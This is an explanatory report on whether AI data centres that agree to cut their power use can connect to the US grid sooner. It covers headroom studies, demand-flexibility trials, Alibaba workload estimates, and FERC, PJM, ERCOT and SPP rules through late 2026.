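Utilities can also make room for data centres by rerouting power. In *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity*, Fatima and Li (2026) studied a local distribution network, the low-voltage system that serves streets and small businesses. One congested point could take a data centre of about 10.5 MW. Delaying computing work and using the site's backup batteries raised this limit by 2% to 5%. When the utility instead changed which switches were open to reroute power to the area, the limit rose by 42% to 45%. With both measures,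 it reached 15.3 to 16 MW.

A 500 MW campus connects to high-voltage lines, so these percentages don't carry over to it, but the PJM study has a comparable result for those lines. Utilities usually give a line a fixed rating based on cautious assumptions about the weather, although wind and cold air cool the wires and let them carry more. When Brancucci and colleagues adjusted the ratings to the weather, Hare needed no cuts at 500 MW and three hours of cuts at 700 MW. They used typical wires for each voltage, so the utility would have to check its own lines before relying on this result.

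### Developers often choose places with little room

The national total of spare capacity is useful only if companies build data centres where that capacity is. Johnson and colleagues tested this using a projection, based on announced projects, that data centres will add 49 GW to peak demand between 2024 and 2030. They ran their 16-region model twice, once with the load in its announced locations and once with the same load where the grid could most easily take it. They allowed no new power plants in either run.

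About 40% of the announced load is in Texas and the South Atlantic, a region that includes Virginia. Under the announced plans, the South Atlantic would receive about 13 GW, and data centres there would face cuts in more than 550 hours a year, spread over 88 events, and lose about 2% of their energy. If the load were placed to suit the grid, the South Atlantic would receive less than 4 GW, and no region would lose as much as 0.1%. If losses were capped at 0.1%, six of the 16 regions could not serve their announced load.

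Developers choose sites partly for their fibre-optic cables, land, water and workers. Some developers could still move, so the result for announced sites isn't a fixed limit. But the model leaves out power lines within each region, and Johnson and colleagues say this is probably the main reason their headroom figures are too high. They conclude that the 100 GW promoted by the industry alliance is about twice what even their best-placed cases support within practical limits.

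Planners can combine regional and local tests, but this takes much more work than the Duke calculation. The Electric Power Research Institute's *A Proposed Framework to Assess Headroom for Integrating Data Centers* recommends that planners first estimate the probability of a power shortage across the region and then simulate the grid hour by hour at each connection point.

### Why the saving over a decade looks so much smaller

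In February 2026 Duke published a second study, by Martin Ross and Jackson Ewing, on how flexible data centres would change what utilities build over the next five to ten years. In its mildest case, data centres disconnect completely during the most expensive 1% or 2% of hours. According to Latitude Media, this reduces construction of new gas plants by up to 15%, or about 12 GW. These figures imply that utilities would otherwise build around 80 GW of new gas plants.

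The 12 GW figure and the 2025 study's 76 to 126 GW measure different things. The 2025 study counts how much new load a grid could serve if nobody built anything, while the 12 GW is the gas capacity that utilities would no longer need in a future where they can build whatever is cheapest. The smaller figure therefore doesn't contradict the larger ones, even though data centres give up more to achieve it. They would disconnect for 1% of the year, or 88 hours without any grid power, while the 76 GW figure requires cuts equal to only 22 such hours.

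The size of a flexible load can differ widely from the amount of new capacity it saves, even on the same grid. Suppose a grid with 100 GW of plants gains a 10 GW data centre, and its existing plants can supply only half of the extra energy at a reasonable cost. Without flexibility, the utility might build 5 GW of efficient gas plants to run most of the year and 5 GW of batteries or simple turbines for the peak. If the data centre switches off at the peak, the utility can skip the batteries and turbines, but it would still build the gas plants to supply the data centre the rest of the time. The 10 GW of flexible load therefore saves 5 GW of new capacity.

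Brancucci and colleagues estimated that each gigawatt of new data centre load in PJM would lead to 2.17 GW of new plants and batteries, including 1.1 GW of gas plants and 775 MW of batteries. The total exceeds 1 GW partly because PJM credits a battery with less than half of its rated power. If data centres agreed to cuts on 20% of the load, PJM could avoid 273 MW of that construction, most of it batteries.

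Ross and Ewing found that utilities would avoid nearly 20% of new gas construction if 20% of data centre demand were flexible throughout the year, and nearly 50% if 50% were flexible. Moving data centres to regions with cheap power had a greater effect than shifting their work to other times, according to the Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026). The institute asks readers to treat the specific results as "illustrative of broad trends".

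*Shift or curtail?* estimates a much higher figure, 44 GW of gas plants avoided by 2038 in PJM alone. It assumes that 70% of data centre load is flexible and that data centres make up 31% of PJM's peak demand by then. In its scenario with no carbon limit, flexibility raised PJM's 2038 emissions by 33%, because existing coal plants ran more in place of the gas plants that utilities didn't build.

The 2025 study is more relevant to a company that wants power in 2027, since few new plants can open by then. The 2026 study matters more for electricity bills and for what happens once the existing spare capacity is used up.

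### A cold spell that lasts for days

Flexible data centres could face several times as many hours of power cuts in extreme conditions as in an average year. Muthiah and Parmar, two managers at the consultancy ICF, described its modelling of PJM in an opinion article for Utility Dive. ICF expects PJM to gain 16.2 GW of dependable generating capacity by 2030, enough for 13.5 GW of new firm load. PJM could then add 30 GW of flexible load, which would face cuts in about 80 hours in an average year and more than 300 to 400 in extreme conditions. These figures exclude any cuts for local line limits.

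The article doesn't specify how deep the cuts would be. If the 80 hours are complete shutdowns, they amount to 0.9% of the load's annual energy, and the estimate is close to the Duke study's 23.6 GW for PJM at 1%. If they include partial cuts, ICF's estimate implies far more room than Duke's. Either way, a contract based on the average would leave a data centre unprepared for a year with four or five times as many hours.

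Cold is harder to manage than heat. On a hot day, demand usually peaks in the afternoon or evening and falls overnight, so batteries can recharge and delayed jobs can run. In a severe cold spell, heating keeps demand high through the night and into the morning, solar farms produce little, and power plants compete with household heating for gas. PJM's credits for different resources reflect this risk. In the PJM study, a solar farm counts for 6% of its rated power, but would count for 27% if the main risk came in summer. In *Shift or curtail?*, a four-hour battery counts for 22%.

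All of Hare's cuts fell between January 21 and 23, although PJM's demand peaks in summer. The longest cut required 2,299 megawatt-hours, about four times what the proposed battery could store, so gas generators and slower computing had to cover the rest. Shortages of generation would add about 32 hours of cuts a year, in two or three events of up to 16 hours, mostly in extreme weather. Brancucci and colleagues added these hours to the local ones but didn't test whether the two kinds of cuts would fall on the same days. If they did, Hare could face one long emergency, with little chance to recharge the battery between cuts.

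The cuts last longer as more data centres connect. In the model that Johnson and colleagues used, the longest event in the worst region lasted 43 hours with 100 GW of new load across the country and 113 hours, nearly five days, with 125 GW. Many of the hours in such events need only shallow cuts, but a four-hour battery would still cover less than a tenth of the 43 hours, and delaying jobs by a few hours would only move them to another hour of the same emergency. The model uses only 2024 weather, so it doesn't include a rare, widespread cold spell.

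The Duke method could overstate spare capacity during blackouts. In February 2021, power plants and gas supplies in Texas failed in the cold, and ERCOT cut off millions of customers for days. Recorded demand fell because those customers were using no electricity. Unless the researchers removed those readings as errors, their formula would show plenty of room for data centres when the grid had none.

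Neighbouring regions usually help one another through shortages, but a widespread cold spell can leave them all short at once. Some grids may have relied on imported power to meet the record peaks that the Duke study uses as limits. If their neighbours also filled their spare capacity with data centres, they would have less power to send. The South Atlantic would be especially exposed, because serving its announced data centres without new plants would require about 29 TWh of extra imports a year.

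The same problem limits moving work between regions. A company can shift computing from a cold region to a mild one, but not to a neighbouring region where the operator is also cutting power to data centres. Adjusting line ratings to the weather is more useful in winter, since cold air lets wires carry more, and it could remove most of Hare's cuts. It would not help a region that has run out of power to send.

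## How much power an AI data centre can dependably give up

The headroom estimates assume that new data centres will switch off whenever the grid has no room for them. A grid operator who connects a site on that assumption needs to know how many megawatts the site will shed, for how long, and how often it will succeed when called on. Together, these three numbers describe the site's dependable flexibility, for example "10 MW for four hours, 95 times out of 100". A description such as "25% flexible" is incomplete because it leaves out the duration and reliability.

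A data centre can draw less from the grid by computing less or by supplying some of its own power. The industry alliance behind the 100 GW figure counts both as flexibility. Google, the chip maker Nvidia and Emerald AI, a startup whose software controls data centres' power use, launched the alliance in September 2026. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) lists shifting computing work, discharging batteries and running generators as ways to be flexible. A data centre can therefore count as flexible even if its computers never slow down.

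### Slowing, pausing, postponing and moving work

The gentlest method is to lower the power limit on each chip, which then reduces its voltage and clock speed and keeps working more slowly. Power falls faster than speed, so a small reduction in power slows the work only a little. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this method on Nvidia A100 chips, which normally draw up to 400 watts. Limits close to 400 watts slowed the work modestly, and lower limits slowed it more. At mid-range limits, pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, lost more speed than fine-tuning, the shorter stage that adapts an existing model. Software can change the limits in seconds and keep them in place for as long as customers accept slower work.

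Pausing a job cuts more power. Training programs regularly save their progress in a checkpoint, from which they can resume later. If the software has time to save just before a pause, little is lost. If it has to stop without warning, it loses all work since the last checkpoint, which averages half an hour for a site that saves every hour. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026), an analysis of records from the Chinese company Alibaba, estimates that repeating the lost work after a four-hour pause raises the site's total energy use by 12.5% of the amount cut during the pause. A chip with a paused job still draws about a fifth of its rated power unless the operator shuts the server down.

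An operator can also postpone the start of batch jobs, which have no user waiting for an immediate answer. Su, Du and Wang (2026), in *Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers*, simulated this using one day of an older Alibaba record, with 7,828 jobs and a total load of about 540 kilowatts (kW). In a 25-minute window in the afternoon, postponing jobs within their normal waiting times cut the load by 10.8 kW, or 2%. Letting each job wait longer, by up to its own running time, raised the cut to 32.5 kW, or 6%. With a moderate allowance for delay, the site could sustain a 10 kW cut for 340 minutes, but a 15 kW cut for only 195 minutes and a 20 kW cut for only 120.

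Data centres may be able to cut their power use by sending work that can't wait to another site. In *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) ran the same chatbot model on two groups of 80 Nvidia chips, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago, each drawing 60 kW. They lowered the power limit on the Ashburn chips over 15 minutes and held it there for three hours. The program that distributes users' requests detected the slowdown and sent about 10% of Ashburn's traffic to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. In Ashburn, the average wait for the first word of a reply grew by about 30 milliseconds, too little for a user to notice.

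The requests in this trial came from a benchmarking program rather than real users, and spare chips in Chicago switched on to handle them. A company whose other sites are full would have to displace work at those sites. Moving a training job is harder than redirecting a short request, since the company has to save the job, copy it and restart it elsewhere. Training a single model across several sites at once is a separate technical problem.

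### Batteries and generators

Batteries let a site cut its grid power without slowing any computers, but only until they run out. According to *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), a report from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and its partners, grid batteries typically last two to four hours and become expensive for longer or repeated cuts. They also have to recharge, which adds to demand after the emergency.

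Batteries can still be enough to secure a grid connection. In Oregon, the developer Aligned Data Centers is installing a 31 MW battery that the local utility, Portland General Electric, can use remotely to lower the site's grid demand at peak hours. Latitude Media (2026) reported that this should let the site open two years ahead of schedule. Manufacturers are also adapting the backup batteries that keep computers running after a power failure until the generators start, so that they can help the grid too.

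Generators can run for as long as they have fuel, so they are the obvious choice for a cold spell lasting several days. But rules on emissions and running hours restrict their use, and Latitude Media describes them as a short-term solution. Curtailment does not apply to sites that run entirely on their own power plants.

### The Phoenix and London trials

In May 2025, Emerald AI tested its software on 256 chips in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona, together with Nvidia, EPRI and the utility Salt River Project. On both test days, the software met targets that two local utilities had helped set. It cut power by 25% over 15 minutes, held the cut for three hours while regional demand peaked, and returned to normal without drawing more than before. It also passed a re-enactment of a California grid emergency from August 2020, cutting power by 15% and then by another 10%.

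The trial included 33 experiments of three to six hours with 212 jobs. Each job's label set its maximum slowdown at 0%, 10%, 25% or 50%. The software met every power target and kept every job within its limit.

The labels made this easier, because jobs that could slow by at least 25% occupied between 56% and 88% of the chips in the four mixes of work that Colangelo and colleagues used. They chose the labels with their industry partners, based on what customers typically expect, so the trial doesn't show how many paying customers would accept a 50% slowdown. They also left live services, where users are waiting for a reply, untouched.

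The 25% refers to power drawn by the chips, which account for only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. If everything else had kept drawing the same power, a 25% cut in chip power would have reduced the whole site's demand by about 10%. Other processors and cooling systems use somewhat less power when the chips slow down, so the true reduction would probably be between 10% and 25%.

The second trial took place in London over five days in December 2025. Emerald AI, EPRI, Nvidia, the network company National Grid and the cloud company Nebius ran it on 96 newer chips that drew 130 kW in total. National Grid and EPRI sent 22 requests for power cuts containing more than 200 separate power targets, and the system met them all. (Summaries of the trial, including one passage in Williams and colleagues, sometimes describe the 200 targets as 200 events.)

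One request copied a British emergency in August 2019, when two power plants dropped out after a lightning strike and about 1.1 million customers lost power. The chips cut their power by 30% within 40 seconds. In a separate surprise test, they cut it by 40% in about a minute. The longest cut, of 10%, lasted just over ten hours, and the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal speed during that time.

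The London trial improved on the Phoenix trial. Emerald AI didn't know in advance when requests would arrive or how large they would be, and its software had no schedule of when jobs would start and stop. Nebius also supplied meter readings for whole racks of equipment, which allowed a check on the measurements from the chips.

But Nebius had taken the chips out of normal service for the test, according to EPRI's summary, *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)*, which calls the trial "small-scale". The jobs were mainly fine-tuning runs on publicly available models. The ten-hour cut reduced power draw by only 13 kW. The Stargate campus in Abilene will draw about 9,000 times as much power as the whole London test. At that size, an operator also has to coordinate cooling and electrical equipment across many thousands of chips.

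Emerald AI sells the software, so it has a commercial interest in the results, and Nvidia is a partner in the trials and an investor in the company. The utilities had a role in setting the tests, which reduces the risk of bias somewhat. The main uncertainty is whether a working data centre has as much interruptible work as the mixes of jobs used in the trials.

A 96 MW data centre in Manassas, Virginia, is meant to demonstrate the same approach at about 700 times the size of the London trial. Micek reported in October 2025 that it would open in the first half of 2026, but by August 2026 it was expected to open later that year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Data center power startup Emerald AI raises $150M at $1.05B valuation* (2026). SiliconANGLE also reports that a commercial site in California "flexed its entire load" during a period of peak demand, but does not give the site's size or how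 much of the cut came from batteries or generators. The City of Santa Clara, which owns its electric utility, has announced a pilot of several megawatts at a data centre that Nvidia uses for AI work.

### What 155,410 working chips could have given up

Li instead estimated how much interruptible work a company already has. Alibaba has published hourly data on 155,410 AI chips in 17 clusters over 185 days, including how many chips each type of job occupied, how busy the chips were and what priority the job had. The chips were used for training, live services, batch inference and development work.

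The record contains no power readings, so Li estimated the power from the chips' activity:

chip power = rated power × (0.2 + 0.8 × activity)

The 0.2 is the share that an idle chip draws. The activity term runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the type of job and how busy the chip is. Li then added the power drawn by the servers' other processors and idle chips, and multiplied the total by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses. Repeating the calculation 300 times with different assumptions gave an average load of 55.8 MW for the "site", meaning the whole fleet of clusters, with a plausible range of 46 to 69 MW.

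Alibaba's scheduling system can stop low-priority jobs at short notice to make room for more important ones, so Li counted these jobs as available for curtailment. They accounted for 5.99 MW, but the idle chips would still draw 2.44 MW after the jobs stopped. Alibaba could therefore have cut an average of 3.55 MW immediately, which is 12.1% of the power used for all jobs and 6.35% of the power used by the site.

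The amount of low-priority work rises and falls, so a grid operator can't rely on the average. For each possible starting hour, Li found the lowest amount of stoppable work over the next one to 24 hours, then calculated the amount available from 95% of starting hours. Longer commitments are harder to meet because a single hour with too little stoppable work breaks the commitment.

| Length of the cut | Cut available 95% of the time | Share of the average site load |
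|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.51 MW | 4.5% |
| 2 hours | 2.42 MW | 4.3% |
| 4 hours | 2.32 MW | 4.2% |
| 8 hours | 2.16 MW | 3.9% |
| 24 hours | 1.95 MW | 3.5% |

These figures combine 13 clusters, so a surplus of low-priority work in one can offset a shortage in another. On its own, the average cluster could promise only 38% of its average stoppable load for four hours, compared with 66% for the 13 together. The combined figure would have reached 73% if the clusters had varied independently, but their stoppable loads tended to rise and fall together. A company should therefore expect to promise less for a single site than the table suggests.

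Alibaba's fleet also changed during the six months. When Li set the promised cut using eight weeks of data and tested it on the next four, the 24-hour promise held 91% of the time on average, below the 95% target. To meet the target, Li would have had to lower the promise to 1.73 MW.

The jobs still have to be done after the cut. If the rest of the fleet used 10% more power after a four-hour cut of 2.32 MW, catching up would take about four and a half hours.

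### How far to trust the 6%

Li calls the figures an upper limit on the power that the counted jobs could deliver. The record doesn't show whether low-priority jobs had saved their progress or how many would restart successfully. If only half of the stoppable work could stop on request, the four-hour promise would fall to 1.16 MW. The estimate also assumes that no other jobs would take over the freed chips. Using measured rather than assumed power for some of the chips changed the share of job power that could stop from 12.1% to between 10.4% and 13.2%. The power model is therefore probably a smaller source of error than the choice of which jobs to count.

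That choice probably makes the 6% too low as an estimate of what is technically possible. The low-priority jobs are those Alibaba was willing to interrupt in normal business, when nobody was offering it an earlier grid connection in return. Li excluded high-priority training and batch work, which used another 33% of the job power, and didn't count savings from running chips more slowly, which was the main method in the trials.

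If stopping the excluded high-priority training and batch work saved the same proportion of its power as stopping low-priority jobs, the average cut would rise from 3.55 MW to roughly 9.3 MW, or 17% of site power. Alibaba would have to stop all its training and batch work to achieve this. Shutting down the idle servers or slowing the live services would save further power.

The Alibaba record covers one company, and the mix of work elsewhere could be very different. A site devoted to training has much more work that can pause than a site that mainly serves users. The two trials show how far a cluster can cut its power when most of its jobs are flexible, and Li's study suggests that few jobs in a busy commercial fleet were already flexible.

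### What has to fill the gap

The Duke headroom estimate assumes cuts averaging about a quarter of the new load, so an average cut at a 100 MW data centre would be 26 MW. At Alibaba's average of 6.35%, stopping low-priority work would provide about 6 MW, and the other 20 MW would have to come from slowing chips or using batteries or generators. If software could deliver the 25% achieved in Phoenix across the whole site, it would cover an average cut by itself.

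A 25% cut would still not cover the worst hours. Colangelo and colleagues write that cutting power by roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year could unlock up to 100 GW. They treat the average cut in the Duke study as the largest, but the study's deepest cuts remove the whole load.

Li tested how this difference affects the headroom in the southern part of MISO, where demand peaked at 32.4 GW in 2024 and 2025. Li added a new load that followed the Alibaba power pattern and checked that total demand never passed a limit. One version of the test set the limit 5% above the peak and allowed cuts in up to 0.5% of hours. The other set it exactly at the peak.

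| Share of the new load that can switch off | Headroom, limit 5% above the peak | Headroom, limit at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 GW | 0 GW |
| The share in the Alibaba record | 1.81 GW | 0 GW |
| 20% | 2.11 GW | 0 GW |
| All of it | 3.05 GW | 0.94 to 3.09 GW |

(The range in the last row depends on how many hours of cuts the test allows.)

A data centre that can cut its power by 20% still adds 80% of it to the peak. If the grid has no capacity above its previous peak, partial flexibility creates no headroom. With a 5% margin, a load with the Alibaba level of flexibility could use only 7% more power than an inflexible one. This calculation leaves out power lines, reserves and plant failures, but it shows that the depth of the cut in the worst hour matters more than the average cut.

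In the worst hours, each site therefore needs batteries or generators for its full load, or must stop computing.

### An hour of curtailment against a year of delay

A data centre loses few hours to curtailment compared with those it gains by connecting earlier. At a curtailment rate of 0.5%, it loses energy equal to 44 hours at full load each year.

Connecting one year sooner gives the site 8,760 extra hours, or more than 8,700 after subtracting the 44 hours of cuts. Even over a ten-year flexible contract, the cuts would total 438 hours. The company would be worse off only if each curtailed hour did more than 20 times as much harm as an ordinary hour of computing was worth.

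A data centre can lose a larger share of its computing than of its energy. In the Alibaba record, low-priority jobs used a fifth of the job power, but stopping them would have saved only 6.35% of the site's power. At that ratio, a site that relied entirely on pausing work would lose about 140 full-load hours of computing a year instead of 44. Over ten years it would lose 1,400 hours, and the break-even point would fall from 20 times the value of an ordinary hour to about six times. Lowering chip power limits would reduce computing much less, and using batteries would cost money instead.

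This comparison assumes the company's chips and building are ready and would otherwise sit idle. If the chips arrive late, or the company could use them at another site, the extra year is worth much less. The cuts could also exceed 0.5% in a bad year or when other flexible customers use the same headroom. Still, a site that lost 2% of its energy each year, the figure Johnson and colleagues found for the South Atlantic, would take 50 years to lose what it gained by opening a year early.

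### Why operators still hesitate

Only a data centre that is waiting for power can trade flexibility for an earlier connection. A site that already has a firm connection would be giving up computing for a demand response payment, and that payment would have to be high because the chips cost far more than the electricity they use. Latitude Media reports doubts that companies would agree to stay flexible indefinitely unless regulators forced them to.

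Service promises can make even a few hours offline very expensive. A cloud company that promises its customers 99.9% availability can be offline for less than nine hours a year, but a site that met a 0.5% curtailment rate through full shutdowns would be offline for 44 hours. To keep its promise, the company would need backup power or spare chips elsewhere. Colangelo and colleagues suggest offering customers lower prices or more computing in return for slower service, which would show how much of the customers' work is flexible.

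Live services are also taking up a larger share of AI computing. Peter Hirschboeck, founder of the energy analysis firm Impact ECI, warned in Latitude Media's account that this could confine software-based flexibility to specialised training sites. Hirschboeck advises Emerald AI, so this isn't a competitor's criticism. The Ashburn trial shows that Latitude Media's claim that inference "can't be slowed" is too strong, but the trial moved only a tenth of the requests and relied on spare chips in Chicago. In Li's power model, a chip serving users draws about 43% of its rated power even when it isn't busy, so power use falls by a smaller proportion than traffic.

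Data centres and utilities also lack a common description of what a flexible site must do. In June 2026, Trabish reported in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that they were still looking for shared operating guidelines. EPRI has proposed five classes of flexibility, which specify how much warning a site needs, how deep and long its cuts can be, how often it can repeat them, how quickly its power changes and how reliably it responds. More than 50 organisations, including Google, Meta and the grid operators MISO and SPP, have signed a letter supporting the scheme.

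## Whether agreeing to be cut gets a data centre connected sooner

Being able to cut its power use gets a data centre connected sooner only where the grid operator's rules give credit for it. Few American grids had such rules by December 2026, and most of those rules were about a year old or less.

*How DOE's Proposed Large Load Interconnection Process Could Unlock the Benefits* (Farmer, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) defines a flexibility commitment as a customer's promise to stop drawing some or all of its power when the grid operator tells it to, "on terms specified in advance". People also use "flexibility" more loosely, for at least four arrangements that offer a data centre very different things.

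| Arrangement | When the operator can cut the site | What the site gets | Examples, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid demand response | During events that the programme defines | Payments or bill credits | Long established on most grids |
| Non-firm connection until upgrades finish | When the grid lacks room, until the upgrades are ready | Power before the upgrades are ready, then firm service | PJM, for sites beside power plants; terms still changing |
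| Permanent non-firm connection | When the grid lacks room, indefinitely | Power without some of the upgrades | PJM, for sites beside power plants; terms still changing |
| Legal duty to disconnect | During a declared emergency | Permission to connect, with no gain in speed | Texas, for new loads of 75 MW and above |

### Why payments do not shorten the wait

Demand response pays customers that already have a connection, so it can't help one that is waiting for power. In 2024, an advisory board to the US energy secretary could not find any data centre that changed its operations to suit the grid in return for payment, according to Farmer and colleagues. Isaac Barrow, who manages data centre growth at the Oregon utility Portland General Electric, told Construction Dive that ordinary bill credits are too small to guarantee that AI data centres will reduce their lucrative work.

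How small these payments are depends on what computing is worth. Farmer and colleagues cite one estimate that it commonly exceeds $750 to $2,000 per megawatt-hour, and another that an AI data centre loses roughly $250,000 for each megawatt-hour it goes without. The lower estimate looks like the value of an ordinary hour's work, and the higher one like the damage from an outage. *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026), written for investors, reports that PJM's latest capacity auction reached its price cap of $325 per megawatt-day. At that price, one megawatt of demand response would earn about $119,000 a year. If PJM called for the equivalent of 22 full hours of cuts, the data centre would be paid $5,400 for each megawatt-hour lost, which is well above the lower estimate but only 2% of the higher one.

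An earlier connection gives data centre operators a much stronger reason to accept power cuts. Steven Carlini of the equipment maker Schneider Electric doubts that operators want to slow their work, but he told Construction Dive that they would rather have 80% of a data centre than none.

### Non-firm connections, temporary and permanent

In December 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered PJM to create three services for co-located load, meaning a data centre wired to a power plant's side of its grid connection. The services are examples of how temporary and permanent non-firm connections work.

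Under PJM's ordinary firm service, a large data centre would probably have to wait for every upgrade needed to serve it reliably, according to *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, a guide to the order by the law firm Foley & Lardner. The interim non-firm service lets the site connect earlier if it accepts interruptions until the upgrades are ready, when its service becomes firm. The interruptions should be temporary, but how long they last depends on when the utility finishes the work.

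Non-firm contract demand leaves a data centre open to cuts with no planned end date. According to Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers*, the site pays for transmission as it uses it, and PJM doesn't have to serve it when the grid has no capacity available. A data centre can instead choose firm contract demand, which reserves a fixed number of megawatts, and PJM has no duty to supply more. A developer might want a mix of the two. Hare, one of the sites in the PJM simulation, could in principle reserve as firm the 154 MW that the grid can supply in every hour and accept interruptions on the rest.

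PJM filed its terms for these services in February 2026. In June, FERC upheld its finding that PJM's rules were inadequate and required further changes (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions*, 2026). So a data centre beside a power plant has had a right in principle to an interruptible connection for a year, but the terms that a lender or an engineer would want to read are still changing.

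### The duty to disconnect in Texas

Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, is the best-known law on cutting power to data centres. It requires new loads of 75 MW or more to have equipment that lets ERCOT disconnect them remotely. Farmer and colleagues stress that ERCOT can do this only during a declared energy emergency, and contrast this with a commitment whose terms a customer and an operator agree in advance.

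The duty to disconnect in an emergency protects other customers, because ERCOT could cut off large data centres as well as homes in a crisis like that of February 2021. But a developer can't get a faster connection by accepting the duty, since every large newcomer has to accept it. It also doesn't reward a developer for offering a hundred hours of cuts when supply is tight but there is no emergency.

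Texas has tried to shorten the wait by discouraging speculative requests, with mixed success. In September 2026 the state's Public Utility Commission adopted softer connection rules than it had proposed in March, dropping a non-refundable fee and giving projects longer to meet their deadlines for switching on (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Weak projects can therefore hold their places more cheaply than the commission first intended. Farmer and colleagues cite a report from October 2025 that ERCOT had connected or approved only about 6.5 GW out of 130 GW requested over ten months.

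### The fast conditional service on the Great Plains

SPP, which runs the grid on the Great Plains, has gone furthest in offering faster connection in exchange for flexibility. Its Conditional High Impact Large Load Service connects data centres and other large users quickly if they let SPP cut their supply when the grid is under strain. FERC approved the service in June 2026 (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service*).

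The service is a non-firm connection that a customer chooses, so it is close to the arrangement in the headroom studies. But it covers only part of the country, which has about a tenth of the headroom in the Duke calculation. The service is also too new to have a record of how many hours SPP cuts its customers, which a company would want to know before building a site around it.

### What the federal order of June 18 requires

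On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads. In its order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC praised SPP's steps as "innovative and proactive". It found that PJM's rules appeared unjust or unreasonable and gave PJM and the owners of its transmission lines 60 days to defend the rules or explain how to fix them.

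PJM had to explain, among other things, why it lacked a service for flexible large loads. FERC suggested defining a large load as a single-site commercial or industrial customer with a peak of at least 50 MW, connected at more than 69 kilovolts and not co-located with a power plant. The load would count as flexible if it were "willing and able" to limit what it draws from the transmission system under certain conditions. The definition doesn't set how many hours or how much power a load must cut, so each grid operator still has to decide. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026) lists the kinds of service FERC had in mind, including the interim and contract-demand arrangements that PJM was already drawing up for co-located sites.

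FERC also asked PJM to report within 30 days on how it would find enough generation. PJM had forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW of that growth.

The orders apply only to regional grid operators. Southern Company, for example, is outside any regional market, so its large customers depend on what the utility and its state regulators offer. FERC left open a wider rulemaking that could cover the rest of the country, according to the law firm White & Case. RMI, an energy research institute, notes that FERC asked less of SPP because it had already dealt with several of the problems.

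PJM then asked FERC to pause the case while it consulted its members. According to an August order (FERC, 2026), PJM planned to base its services for flexible loads on its work for co-located loads, with meetings running until September 16. The main grid operators filed their proposals on November 16. PJM proposed studying requests from large loads and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other parties have 30 days to comment on such filings, so FERC was still collecting responses at the start of December.

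A one-year study would help developers who now can't get an answer, but it shortens only the study. If the study finds an overloaded line and the site wants firm service, the developer still has to wait for the utility to build more capacity.

### PJM's plan to cut new data centres first

PJM also tried to address its shortage of generating capacity through curtailment. In a July filing, PJM (2026) told FERC that it was working on an emergency purchase of new generation and a framework for service when capacity runs short. It filed the framework on August 13.

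Under this plan, a new load of 50 MW or more that did not bring its own new capacity would have gone into the Interim Resource Adequacy Service. From June 1, 2027, PJM could have cut off these customers before any others when supply was short. A data centre could have avoided this by signing up new capacity. According to Gayed, PJM would also have stopped buying capacity for these customers, starting with the auction for 2029/30.

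That rule would have made the cuts valuable to other customers. If PJM buys reserves for a data centre that has promised to switch off, those customers pay for plants that the promise was supposed to make unnecessary. If PJM doesn't buy them, it has to be certain that the data centre will switch off.

FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on October 9, including the interim service and the "bring your own new capacity" rules (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Gayed quotes a legal objection from FERC, that the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". Most data centres are retail customers, whom the states regulate. FERC accepted only the 50 MW definition and a registry of large loads. PJM can file again.

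In its ruling, FERC objected to PJM placing obligations directly on retail customers. It did not find that the cuts would fail, so the ruling doesn't support Gayed's broad conclusion that a grid can't solve a shortage through curtailment. A load that reliably disappears at the peak doesn't add to PJM's shortage. Gayed's argument about supply is stronger, because the latest auction attracted only 525 MW of new generation and upgrades, a small fraction of the growth that PJM expects from data centres.

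Bringing new capacity can be slow too. Three days before the ruling, Google agreed to buy 890 MW of additional output from upgrades at 11 Constellation nuclear units. The first upgrade should be ready by 2028 and the last by the end of 2032. A data centre that had to wait for all of them would be connected no sooner than if it had waited for the transmission upgrades that developers are trying to avoid.

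### The market monitor's objection

PJM's independent market monitor, which watches its markets for abuse and bad design, has called flexible data centre load a "regulatory fiction" if the operator has no binding power to cut it. If the grid connects 10 GW of data centres on the understanding that they will switch off during a shortage, and they don't, the operator has to black out other customers.

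On November 25, 2025, the monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM should connect large data centres only when it had enough transmission and generation to serve them reliably. State regulators in the region describe the request in their response, OPSI's *Motion for Acceptance of Late-Filed Answer and Answer* (2025). The monitor wanted large loads to wait in a queue until the capacity existed. PJM's board preferred a package that would give new power plants a faster track and let data centres choose between bringing capacity and accepting cuts.

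PJM replied that the complaint was an attempt to narrow its options while it and FERC were still working on the rules. FERC denied the complaint, as RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint* reports. The monitor's practical objection survived the denial and gained some force in October, when FERC refused to let PJM create the curtail-first class. PJM now lacks both the queue the monitor wanted and the curtailment power that would have answered the monitor's criticism.

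Utilities could avoid relying on a data centre's promise to cut its demand by controlling its connection themselves. Silicon Valley Power, the city-owned utility in Santa Clara, wants complete control of the breaker that connects a data centre in return for a faster connection. Its chief operating officer, Chris Karwick, told Construction Dive that this is "non-negotiable".

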